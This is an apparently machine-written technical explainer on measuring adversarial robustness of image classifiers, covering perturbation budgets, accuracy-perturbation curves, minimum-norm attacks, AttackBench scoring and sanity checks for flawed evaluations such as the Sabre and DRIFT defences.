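For a linear classifier with two classes, there is a useful relation between the norms. If the score is m above the decision boundary and the weights are w, the dual norm gives the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary: m/‖w‖₁ under ℓ∞, m/‖w‖₂ under ℓ2 and m/‖w‖∞ under ℓ1. Since ‖w‖₂² is at most ‖w‖₁ × ‖w‖∞, a classifier that withstands budgets of ε∞ and ε₁ also withstands an ℓ2 budget of

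√(ε∞ × ε₁).

With the standard CIFAR-10 budgets, this value is 0.61, slightly above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. With the ImageNet budgets, it is 0.79, far below the ℓ2 budget of 3.0. The ImageNet ℓ2 budget is therefore much larger than the other two budgets would imply.

Deep networks seem to follow a similar rule. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with pairs of budgets that had the same product, ranging from 16/255 with 6 to 4/255 with 24. The resulting networks had similar ℓ2 robustness.

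### Pixel scale and normalisation

Some budgets are confusing only because of their units. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) lists ImageNet budgets starting at 150 for ℓ2 and 9,562.5 for ℓ1 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, which are 0.59 and 37.5 on the 0 to 1 scale. For ℓ∞, the common shorthand 0.031 is slightly less than 8/255. It equals 7.9 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, so an attacker who saves the result as an ordinary 8-bit image can change each pixel value by at most seven levels.

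Normalisation can cause a more serious mistake. Many models subtract the average pixel value from their inputs and divide by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, this makes every perturbation four times larger in the model's units, so a budget of 8/255 applied *after* normalisation changes the original pixels by at most 2/255. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in Redgrave and Czajka's tests, accuracy was 45.5% at 8/255 and 76.0% at 2/255, so this mistake would have inflated the result by about 30 points. The safest solution is to make normalisation the first step inside the model and attack the raw pixels.

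Older results may be impossible to convert. Goodfellow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applied to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not comparable with 8/255. Image size also affects comparisons, except under ℓ∞. Changing every channel of every pixel by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 6.1 at 224 by 224 pixels and 8.1 at 299 by 299, so the same ℓ2 budget allows a smaller change per pixel on a larger image.

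### The training budget and what it costs

Adversarial training also needs a budget, usually the same one used for testing. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks were at least as accurate at budgets below the training budget, but the MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply at budgets slightly above it. We therefore can't infer much about a network's accuracy at 0.4 from the fact that it was trained at 0.3.

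A larger training budget usually lowers clean accuracy. *Fast Propagation is Better* (2023) reports these results for ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with "free" adversarial training. Each network was tested at the budget used to train it.

| Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 68.4% | 48.3% |
| 4/255 | 63.4% | 33.1% |
| 8/255 | 52.1% | 12.9% |

The loss of accuracy varies between experiments. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered accuracy by 5.0 points here, 4.2 in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* and only 1.6 in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), all with the same method and type of network. A larger budget can also make training fail. In the last of these papers, a ResNet-50 trained with random-start FGSM had 43.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 and 0% at 4/255, although its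 clean accuracy hardly changed.

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) measured a drop of 20 to 25 points in clean accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 16/255. Giving each training image its own budget recovered at least 10 of those points but lowered accuracy under attack at 16/255 by about 13 points.

Redgrave and Czajka trained networks at a budget of 8/255 and tested them with AutoAttack at several smaller budgets. In the table below, "friendly" training uses the weakest perturbations that still fool the network.

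| Network | Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 93.6% | 37.5% | 5.6% | 0.03% | 0% |
| | PGD | 83.9% | 80.1% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 45.5% |
| | friendly | 83.5% | 76.7% | 69.2% | 52.8% | 24.2% |
| ResNet-50, birds | ordinary | 73.7% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | PGD | 34.6% | 27.8% | 22.2% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| | friendly | 53.2% | 44.0% | 35.3% | 20.9% | 5.6% |

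On CIFAR-10, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 10 points and raised accuracy under attack at 8/255 by 45, which many people would consider worthwhile. On the bird dataset, it lowered clean accuracy by 39 points and raised accuracy under attack by fewer than five. The milder training gave higher accuracy on the birds at every budget, including 8/255. A budget that works for ten easily distinguished classes can be too demanding for 200 similar ones with about 30 training images each.

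Researchers disagree about whether this loss of clean accuracy is inevitable. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that some consider accuracy and robustness inherently opposed, while Yang and colleagues argue that well-separated classes allow both. Yang and colleagues prove that a suitable classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. Bartoldson and colleagues' network is stronger evidence that the two are compatible. After training on 500 million mostly synthetic images, it reached 93.7% clean accuracy and withstood 8/255 attacks on 73.7% of images. Mądry and colleagues' earlier network was much less robust, yet its clean accuracy had fallen from 95.2% to 87.3%. On CIFAR-10, at least, much of the loss seems to come from limited data and computation.

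### Do real attackers stay inside the ball?

Gilmer and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all assumed the same attacker, who receives a random input and may change it only within a small norm ball. They searched for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make undetectable changes, and found no convincing example.

Their examples show how much freedom attackers usually have. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the video or film it from a television, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers design their images from scratch. Malware authors can rewrite a program in any way that keeps it working. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that a stop-sign classifier should be made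 worse on ordinary signs to resist tiny perturbations. The clean-accuracy losses above make this a practical concern.

Carlini and colleagues defend the norm ball as a precise minimum test, because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. They also ask researchers to justify any norm bound they use, and to model a realistic attacker if they present a defence as a security measure. Croce and colleagues similarly call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

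Whether a model must withstand small perturbations to be secure depends on what the attacker can do. Someone who uploads a picture to an automatic filter controls every pixel and can make any small perturbation, so a model that fails against them is not secure. For malware, many small changes to the features that a detector measures correspond to no working program, so a detector could fail on those changes and still catch every real attack. Physical objects are in between, because an attacker cannot set the pixels that a camera will record. Kurakin and colleagues printed attacked images and photographed them with a phone, and a large fraction still fooled the model, even though the attack made no allowance for the camera.

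The argument also requires the correct label to stay the same, which is not always true at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A smaller budget, such as 1/255 or 2/255, is a safer minimum because people rarely notice the change, so an error is much harder to attribute to a change in the correct label.

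## How is accuracy traced as the budget grows?

The standard budgets are mostly conventional, and a result at one of them gives little indication of the model's accuracy at a slightly larger or smaller one. An accuracy-perturbation curve shows robust accuracy at every budget, so there is no need to choose one.

Each input has a smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it. Call the norm of that perturbation the input's distance, d(x). The model withstands every perturbation of size ε exactly when d(x) is greater than ε, so the curve is the share of test inputs whose distance exceeds the budget:

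ρ(ε) = (number of test inputs with d(x) > ε) / (number of test inputs).

An input that the model gets wrong without any attack has a distance of zero.

### A curve from ten inputs

Suppose ten test images have ℓ∞ distances of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 15, in units of 1/255. At a budget of 0, nine distances exceed the budget, so clean accuracy is 90%. Six distances exceed 4 and three exceed 8, so accuracy is 60% at 4/255 and 30% at 8/255. It reaches zero at 15/255. The curve drops by 10 points at each distance and is flat in between.

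The area under this curve equals the mean distance. Each image adds a tenth to the curve's height at budgets from zero up to its distance, so it contributes a tenth of that distance to the area. The ten distances add up to 61, which makes the area 6.1. The curve crosses 50% at the median distance, here between 5 and 6.

Changing the norm changes every input's distance to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, this only stretches or compresses the curve horizontally. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proves this from the dual norms. In the three-input classifier from the FGSM explanation, for example, every input's ℓ1 distance is 1.75 times its ℓ∞ distance if we ignore the limits on pixel values. With a curved decision boundary, the shape of the curve can change too. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly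 1 from a parabola. Accuracy falls from 100% to zero in a single drop under ℓ2, but in several steps under ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

### Older names for the same curve

The idea is older than most work on deep networks. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), the online version of a 2014 journal article, proposed measuring, before deployment, how much a classifier's performance degrades under potential attacks. *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls a graph of this degradation a security evaluation curve. The horizontal axis can be any measure of attack strength, including the number of malicious examples that an attacker adds to the training data.

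Göpfert and colleagues' "robustness curve" plots the error rate, rather than the accuracy, against the budget. They also define a margin curve, which counts an input as failing when the perturbation changes the model's label, whether or not the original label was correct. The margin curve therefore starts at zero, even for an inaccurate classifier.

Few papers reported such curves in 2019 and 2020. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in those years. Twelve gave results for a single budget, five for a few budgets, and five for an extensive range.

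### Rerunning a fixed-budget attack

The simplest way to trace the curve is to run PGD or AutoAttack at several budgets and connect the resulting accuracies. This multiplies the computation by the number of budgets, but an evaluator can avoid much of it by skipping images that were already successfully attacked at a smaller budget. A perturbation that works at 4/255 also lies inside the ball of radius 8/255, so it still counts at the larger budget.

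With the ten images above and budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16, attacking all nine correctly classified images at every budget takes 36 runs. Carrying successes forward reduces this to 9 + 7 + 6 + 3 = 25 runs, if the attack succeeds whenever success is possible. It also corrects cases where an attack does worse with a larger budget, as PGD did in the one-pixel example with steps of 0.25ε.

True accuracy never rises as the budget grows, so between two tested budgets it must lie between the accuracies at those budgets. Here, it could be anywhere from 30% to 60% between 4/255 and 8/255. Joining the tested points with straight lines gives an area of 5.9 instead of 6.1.

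Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, avoid the grid by running a binary search for each image's threshold. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, do the same with ten runs per image. Under ℓ∞ they start at 1/255, doubling the budget after a failure and halving it after a success. Once they have one budget that fails and one that works, they repeatedly test the midpoint. For an image with a threshold of 6/255, the search would try 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, then use the remaining six runs to narrow the gap between the last two to a sixteenth of 1/255. If the attack misses an adversarial input that exists within the budget, the search moves to larger budgets and overestimates the threshold.

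### Fast Minimum-Norm, step by step

A minimum-norm attack searches directly for the smallest successful perturbation, so one run per image gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which is essentially PGD in a ball whose size changes at every step.

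FMN lowers the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score. Call this difference the lead. It is the margin with its sign reversed, so a negative lead means an error. Starting from δ = 0, each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the lead and its gradient g at the current point.
2. Update the budget ε:
   - If no point so far has fooled the model, estimate the distance to the decision boundary by treating the lead as linear. This gives ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + lead/‖g‖_q, where ‖g‖_q is the dual norm.
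   - If the current point is correctly classified but an earlier one was not, raise ε slightly, to ε(1 + γ).
   - If the current point fools the model, store δ if it is the smallest success so far. Then set ε to ε(1 − γ) or to the size of the best stored perturbation, whichever is smaller.
3. Move δ a distance α against the gradient, using the direction −g/‖g‖₂. Project the result onto the ball of radius ε and clip it to the valid pixel range.
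4. Reduce γ and α for the next step.

Both γ and α follow a cosine schedule. Over K steps, γ falls from γ₀ to γ_K according to

γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)).

Suppose an image has one pixel, and raising its value by δ changes the lead to 0.6 − 5δ − 50δ². The lead reaches zero at δ = 0.0704. In the table, α is large enough for the pixel to reach the edge of the ball each time, and γ falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in equal steps.

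| Step | How FMN sets ε | ε | Lead at δ = ε | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | linear estimate, 0.6/5 | 0.120 | −0.72 | wrong |
| 2 | down 30% | 0.084 | −0.17 | wrong |
| 3 | down 25% | 0.063 | 0.09 | correct |
| 4 | up 20% | 0.0756 | −0.06 | wrong |
| 5 | down 15% | 0.0643 | 0.07 | correct |
| 6 | up 10% | 0.0707 | −0.003 | wrong |

The first estimate is too large because the lead falls faster as δ grows. After six steps, the best perturbation is within half a percent of the true minimum.

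This is a rough binary search when the image has only one pixel. With thousands of pixels, repeatedly crossing the decision boundary also lets the point move along it, towards parts closer to the original image. The point can still settle at a local minimum. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes a version that starts with no limit on ε, so the attack can explore freely in its first steps.

Pintor and colleagues measured how many queries, counted as forward passes, the attack needs to get within 10% of the perturbation size it reaches after 1,000 queries. It took 22 queries under ℓ∞ on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, and 631 under ℓ1 on an MNIST network with certified training.

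### Other minimum-norm attacks

| Attack | How it searches | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | treats the classifier as linear, jumps to the nearest estimated boundary, and repeats until the label changes | stops at the first error, however large the perturbation |
| Carlini–Wagner | minimises the perturbation's size plus a constant c times the lead, as long as the lead is positive | needs a new run for each value of c |
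| DDN (decoupled direction and norm) | raises and lowers ε much as FMN does, but rescales every perturbation to a length of exactly ε | works only for ℓ2 |
| FAB | projects both the current point and the original image onto the nearest estimated boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two | needs a gradient for every class, unless it targets one |

FAB, one of AutoAttack's four components, resembles DeepFool but keeps searching after the first misclassification. Each time it fools the model, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues from there. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* reports average ℓ∞ accuracy of 58.8% under DeepFool and 45.5% under FAB with 100 restarts, across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets each.

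PGD with 100 restarts gave 46.1% in the same tests, so it differed from FAB mainly in running time. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, PGD took 31,900 seconds to cover five budgets under ℓ∞ or ℓ2, without carrying successes forward to larger budgets. FAB took 12,093 seconds for all five. PGD takes about 6,400 seconds per budget, so it is faster for a single budget and takes about as long as FAB for two. PGD was also slightly stronger on a subset of ImageNet, where average ℓ∞ accuracy was 26.9% under PGD and 27.8% under FAB, with ten restarts each.

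The minimum-norm Auto-PGD in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines Auto-PGD with FMN's changing budget. It estimates the first ε from the dual norm, then shrinks ε after each success and expands it after each failure. It scales its step size with ε. At Auto-PGD's usual checkpoints, it can also halve the step size and return to the best adversarial input found so far.

### Bounds from above and below

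An attack can overestimate an image's distance but never underestimate it, since any perturbation that fools the model is at least as large as the smallest one that does. Every attack's curve therefore lies on or above the true curve for the same images. (On Göpfert and colleagues' upside-down graph, it lies on or below.) Suppose an attack finds distances of 7 and 20 for the images whose true distances are 5 and 12. At a budget of 6/255, the measured accuracy is then 50% instead of 40%, and the area under the curve rises from 6.1 to 7.1.

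Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certification gives a lower bound. A certificate proves that the model labels an input correctly under every perturbation up to some radius. That radius cannot exceed the distance to the input's nearest adversarial example, so robust accuracy at ε is at least the share of inputs with a certified radius above ε. If only two of the ten images have certified radii above 6/255, true accuracy at that budget is between 20% and the 50% that the attack measured.

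Some methods, such as Zhang and colleagues' verifier, certify only one budget per run, which gives one point of the lower curve. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. It gives each input its own radius, and these radii give a full curve. Three of the five papers with extensive results in Risse and colleagues' survey studied this method. Randomised smoothing's certificates apply to the smoothed classifier, so they are not a lower bound for the original network.

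### What 1,000 test images leave uncertain

Attacks are slow, so researchers often test them on 1,000 images, which adds sampling error. If the true share is ρ, its estimate from n random images has a standard error of

√(ρ(1 − ρ)/n).

At 50% accuracy on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.6 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±3.1 points. At 10% accuracy, the margin is ±1.9 points. Using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images reduces the margin at 50% accuracy to ±1.0 points.

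These margins apply to one budget at a time. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result about sampled distributions, gives a margin of √(ln(40)/(2n)) for the whole curve at 95% confidence, which is ±4.3 points when n is 1,000 images. A weak attack always raises the curve, but sampling error can raise or lower it, so an attack's curve on 1,000 images can fall below the model's true curve for all images of that kind.

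The difference in accuracy between two models can be measured more precisely if both are tested on the same images. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 images, model A withstands an attack on 60 where model B fails, and B withstands it on 40 where A fails. The difference in accuracy is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.0. If each model were tested on its own random set of 1,000 images and had an accuracy near 50%, the standard error would be 2.2.

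### Accuracy against iterations is a different curve

Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against attack strength, meaning the number of iterations or queries, at a fixed budget. This curve falls from left to right, as does the curve of accuracy against budget. But a larger budget gives the attacker more possible perturbations, while more iterations only give it longer to search the same ball. The budget curve is a property of the model, which attacks can estimate. The strength curve also depends on the attack, and it levels off at the accuracy the attack can reach at the chosen budget.

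They argue that the second curve is still useful. A defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 iterations resists an attack better than one whose accuracy falls to zero after 10, even though neither is robust. This difference matters to someone who can limit how often an attacker queries the model.

Their results also show that a defence can resist one attack without being robust. One CIFAR-10 defence adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. At a budget of 8/255, it kept 79.7% accuracy against an attack that uses up to 20,000 queries to estimate gradients from the model's output probabilities. The basic iterative method, which has access to the model's gradients, reduced accuracy to 23.5%. The noise had made the estimated gradients unreliable but had not eliminated the adversarial inputs.

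Pintor and colleagues use a third kind of graph, the query-distortion curve, which plots the median distance an attack has found against the number of queries. It has no fixed budget and is useful mainly for comparing how fast attacks converge.

### Scoring an attack over the whole curve

A stronger attack lowers the curve and so reduces the area under it. But the area alone is hard to interpret because it also depends on the model's clean accuracy, as Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. The area is also infinite if the attack fails on even one image at every budget.

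AttackBench solves both problems by comparing each attack with the best result from a pool of attacks. For each image, it takes the smallest distance that any attack in the pool has found. These distances give a lowest curve with area A*, which reaches zero accuracy at some budget ε₀. An attack with area A, measured only up to ε₀, gets the score

optimality = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A*).

An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ has an area of ρ(0)·ε₀ and scores 0%. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 100%.

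Suppose the ten distances above are the best known. Then ρ(0) is 0.9, ε₀ is 15, their product is 13.5 and A* is 6.1. The attack that found 7 instead of 5 and 20 instead of 12 has an area of 6.6, because the 20 counts as 15. Its score is (13.5 − 6.6)/(13.5 − 6.1), or 93%. An attack that finds perturbations exactly twice as large as the best known has an area of 9.4 and scores 55%.

The most robust image sets ε₀, so a few very robust images inflate the scores of attacks on a model. If the last distance were 30 instead of 15, the attack that doubles every distance would score 76%, though it would be no better than before. A score of 100% means only that no attack in the pool did better.

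Cinà and colleagues used this score to rank 102 implementations of published attacks. They tested them on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, with at most 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or one backward pass. Once an attack reaches the limit, the benchmark gives it correct predictions and zero gradients, so it makes no further progress. The table shows average scores for some of the attacks on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞.

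| Attack | Type | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted | fixed budget, with search | 97.6% |
| Auto-PGD | fixed budget, with search | 97.5% |
| Basic iterative method | fixed budget, with search | 94.6% |
| PDPGD | minimum-norm | 90.8% |
| FGSM | fixed budget, with search | 62.9% |
| DeepFool | minimum-norm | 46.8% |

Minimum-norm attacks are therefore not always better at tracing the curve. Auto-PGD beat all of them here, even though it split its queries among ten budgets, but it took 2.5 times as long as PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack based on primal-dual optimisation. Under ℓ2, DDN and Auto-PGD tied at 92.9%.

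The choice of software can matter more than the choice of attack. Under ℓ1, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the ART library. ART's version made five random starts by default, which used up the queries before the search could reach smaller budgets.

### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

No single attack was best on every image, so *Adversarial Frontiers* combined several in July 2026. Its pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, with random restarts and targeted versions. A greedy procedure divides a fixed number of queries among them, at each step giving more to whichever attack raises the average optimality most per extra query. Under ℓ∞ with 4,000 queries per image, it gave 800 to FMN and 3,200 to two versions of the minimum-norm Auto-PGD, more than half of that for restarts.

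The researchers used 17 robust models to choose the ensembles and 13 others to test them, with 1,000 images per model. To compare the ensembles with AutoAttack over the whole curve, they ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. The table shows results for the 13 test models with ensembles of 12,000 queries. The reference budgets are the standard ones for each norm and dataset.

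| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean optimality of AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Mean optimality of the ensemble | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack, whole curve | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| The same, at the reference budget | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Mean accuracy under the ensemble, relative to AutoAttack, at the reference budget | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

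The ℓ2 result is the most convincing because the ensemble did at least as well by both measures on nearly every model. On one ImageNet model, the ensemble reduced accuracy at the reference budget to 15.5%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 20.3%.

Under ℓ∞, the evidence favours AutoAttack at the standard budget. The ensemble beat it on one model, tied on four and lost on eight, though the average difference was only two images in 1,000. The ensemble's lead over the whole curve is also small, at 0.3 points of optimality. Some of that lead could come from drawing straight lines between ten budgets, which can misstate AutoAttack's area in either direction. The ensembles were built to do well over the whole curve, which puts them at a disadvantage at any single budget.

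AutoAttack stops processing an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds, so the number of queries it uses depends on the model. At the ℓ∞ reference budget, it ranged from 192 to 6,691 per image. For the most robust models, a complete curve takes fewer queries (12,000) than two AutoAttack runs.

Unlike AutoAttack, the ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, so they can badly overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks its gradients. An evaluator can combine the two. If AutoAttack succeeds on an image at 8/255, its smallest adversarial perturbation is at most 8/255, and the combined curve can use that bound wherever the ensemble found only a larger perturbation.

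## What does a curve's shape reveal about a faulty evaluation?

The curve measured with an attack can lie above the true accuracy-perturbation curve, usually by an unknown amount. But every true curve starts at clean accuracy, never rises, and reaches chance or lower once the budget is large enough. If a measured curve lacks any of these properties, the attack has failed somewhere, even if nobody has yet found a better attack.

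### The checks and their reasons

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks based on comparing what different attackers can do:

- Accuracy must not rise with the budget, because the larger ball contains every perturbation in the smaller one.
- An iterative attack must do at least as much damage as a single-step one. It could take the single step first and then try to improve on it.
- Accuracy must fall to chance or below at large budgets. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 already makes most images unrecognisable. With no budget at all, the attacker can replace the picture with one of another class, so the attack should always succeed.
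- More iterations must not lower the loss reached, as long as the attack keeps its best point. If doubling the iterations still produces more errors, the original number was too small.
- Attacks that use gradients must do better than attacks that don't, because an attacker who has the gradients can ignore them. This applies to individual images as well as to the average.

### The budget at which every classifier fails

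Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so none is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.5 can therefore turn every test image into the same uniform grey picture. A classifier gives that picture one label, which is wrong for every image of any other class. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy at 0.5 is at most 10%, however good the defence is. (In an 8-bit file, the levels closest to mid-grey are 127 and 128, so the attacker needs a budget of 128/255, or about 0.502.)

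This attack needs no gradient or search. Carlini and colleagues give a similar limit for ℓ2 attacks on MNIST. The median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so any claim of a median adversarial perturbation larger than 9 must be wrong.

### What each fault looks like on a plot

| What the plot shows | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises at a larger budget | steps that grow with the budget and overshoot, returning the last point instead of the best, masked gradients |
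| The iterative curve lies above the single-step curve | too few steps or too short a step to reach the edge of the ball, returning the last point, a bug |
| The curve levels off well above chance | the same short steps at every budget, gradients of zero, masked gradients |
| The loss is still climbing when the run ends | too few steps |
| The loss swings up and down between steps | steps that are too large |
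| Random noise or another gradient-free attack does more damage | masked gradients |

Suppose an evaluator always runs 20 steps of 1/255 from the original image. No pixel can move by more than 20/255, so the curve is exactly flat beyond that budget. The choice of attack may also be at fault, as with the flat FGSM curve on Inception v3.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports two of these faults in attacks on classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. On one network, Auto-PGD's results were not monotonic in the budget. On another, the gradient at the first step of PGD was exactly zero for all 1,000 bubbles tested, because of the same rounding error that the DLR loss is meant to avoid. With a zero gradient, an attack that starts at the original image never moves, so its curve stays at clean accuracy for every budget. The paper's remedy is a modified DLR loss,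 since the standard version needs a third-highest score and these classifiers have only two classes.

Carrying successes forward from smaller budgets saves computation, but it hides the first fault in the table, because the combined curve cannot rise whatever the attack does. Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, carry results forward this way when testing a detector of false data in power grids. Their check that the loss never falls as the budget grows could therefore catch only a coding error. They also report each attack's separate path, which can still reveal a problem with the search. It is best to plot the raw results before combining them.

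### Sabre

In 2024, a leading security conference accepted a paper on Sabre, a defence that filters inputs before they reach a classifier. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that Sabre's published results failed several of the checks. One result was 92.66% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn any image solid grey. In another, accuracy on a set of spoken commands rose from 83.6% without an attack to 91.2% under FGSM and 95.7% under 20 steps of PGD. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and images of these results, and it identified both as signs of a flawed evaluation.

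The cause was a wrapper in the evaluation code that computed gradients as if the filter left its input unchanged. Athalye and colleagues had proposed this approximation for filters with no usable gradient. Sabre's filter had one, so the wrapper replaced a useful gradient with a worse one. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line. Sabre's designers then revised the code three times, and he broke each revision with a similarly small change.

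| Version | What was wrong with the gradient | Accuracy claimed or first measured | Accuracy after Carlini's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | the wrapper discarded it | 89% | 0% |
| Original, MNIST at 0.3 | the same | – | under 5%, and 0% with 100 steps instead of 7 |
| First revision, MNIST | a faulty rounding function reversed it | – | 79% |
| Second revision, CIFAR-10 | rounding made it zero | 90% | 0% |
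| Third revision, CIFAR-10 | following it raised accuracy | 100% | 4% |

The 79% is not a success for Sabre, because the first revision rounded every MNIST pixel to black or white, and earlier work had reported 87% for rounding alone. The only change in the table's last attack was a minus sign, which made PGD step in the opposite direction.

Sabre's designers acknowledged that the first attack worked, but they defended their evaluation. They accepted the limit at 0.5 in theory but replied that it "does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations". This is a poor defence, because an attacker can easily turn any image grey at that budget, and an attack's failure to find an error does not make the model robust. They attributed the higher accuracy under attack to Sabre filtering noisy inputs more strongly. Even if that is true, an attacker can always leave the input unchanged,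 so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Sabre's designers had a better explanation for why PGD did less damage than FGSM. Standard implementations keep changing an input after it has fooled the model, which may undo the error. But an evaluator can fix that by keeping the best point the attack found. The designers also considered attacks tailored to Sabre outside the scope of their paper, and gradient-free attacks outside their threat model. Carlini replied that an attacker with access to gradients can choose not to use them.

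### A curve that falls too slowly

A curve can also look suspicious without breaking a rule. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) puts four small filters in front of an ImageNet classifier and picks one at random for each pass. It trains the filters to have gradients that point in different directions, so that a perturbation computed through one is less likely to work through another. The table shows accuracy for a vision transformer that scored 80.5% on clean images. The first attack ignores the filters, while the others take them into account and average the gradient over 5, 10 or 20 random draws at each step.

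| Budget | PGD that ignores the defence | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | – | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 76.1% | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 74.7% | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 68.3% | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |
| 16/255 | 63.0% | – | – | – |
| 20/255 | 58.6% | – | – | – |

In the first column, a tenfold increase in the budget lowers accuracy by less than 18 points. Guesmi and Shafique call these figures an upper bound and refer readers to the stricter tests. At 8/255, accuracy under the attack with 20 draws is about a quarter of that in the first column. The 20-draw figures are also upper bounds, since going from 10 draws to 20 still lowered accuracy by about 6 points at both 4/255 and 8/255. The 82.0% at 1/255 is above the clean accuracy, which is impossible on the same images if the attack works. A different test subset or the random choice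 of filters could explain a gap that small.

Their main result for this model at 4/255 is much higher, at 64.2% accuracy. The attack used for that result took five draws and treated the filters as if they changed nothing, although they are differentiable. The same approximation weakened the attack on Sabre. With the filters' real gradients, accuracy was 56.7%.

Guesmi and Shafique also tested for masked gradients by comparing the slope predicted from the gradient in a random direction with the measured slope. The median difference was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they considered small. But the median gradient had a length of 1.67, and an image of the usual size has 150,528 values, so a typical slope in a random direction is about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. The differences were as large as the slopes, so this test provides little evidence about whether the gradients were useful.

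### Curves that pass and are still too high

Suppose an attack on the ten images from the previous section finds perturbations exactly 50% larger than the smallest ones. Its accuracy curve never rises and reaches zero at 22.5/255, far below the grey-image limit, but at 8/255 it shows 50% accuracy when the true value is 30%.

The ℓ2 curve for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had a similar problem. They trained the network against ℓ∞ perturbations but reported that it was also quite accurate at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. Their curve put the median distance above 5, which is high but within the limit of 9. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) reported a median of 1.4 using the Boundary Attack, which moves along the decision boundary and needs only the model's predicted labels. At a budget of 1.5, accuracy was 88% under an iterative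 gradient attack, 37% under the Boundary Attack and 35% under all the paper's ℓ2 attacks combined.

The comparison with a gradient-free attack therefore revealed an error that the curve's shape did not. Masked gradients may partly explain the error. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer filtered out pixels below a certain brightness, which therefore contributed nothing to the gradient. The gradient-based attacks may also have run for too few iterations. In an example from *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018), an attack needed a perturbation of length 4.4 to make the same network classify a 0 as a 5 after 1,000 iterations, but only 2.1 after 10,000.

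*Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress images, argues that if a model consistently fails at larger budgets, its robustness at smaller ones is more likely to be real. This is weak evidence, because the attack in the ten-image example eventually succeeds on every image and its accuracy figure at 8/255 is still 20 points off. A more convincing test in the same study replaced one defence's gradient with random noise and got similar results, which suggests that the real gradient was of little use to the attacker.

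### Automatic indicators of failure

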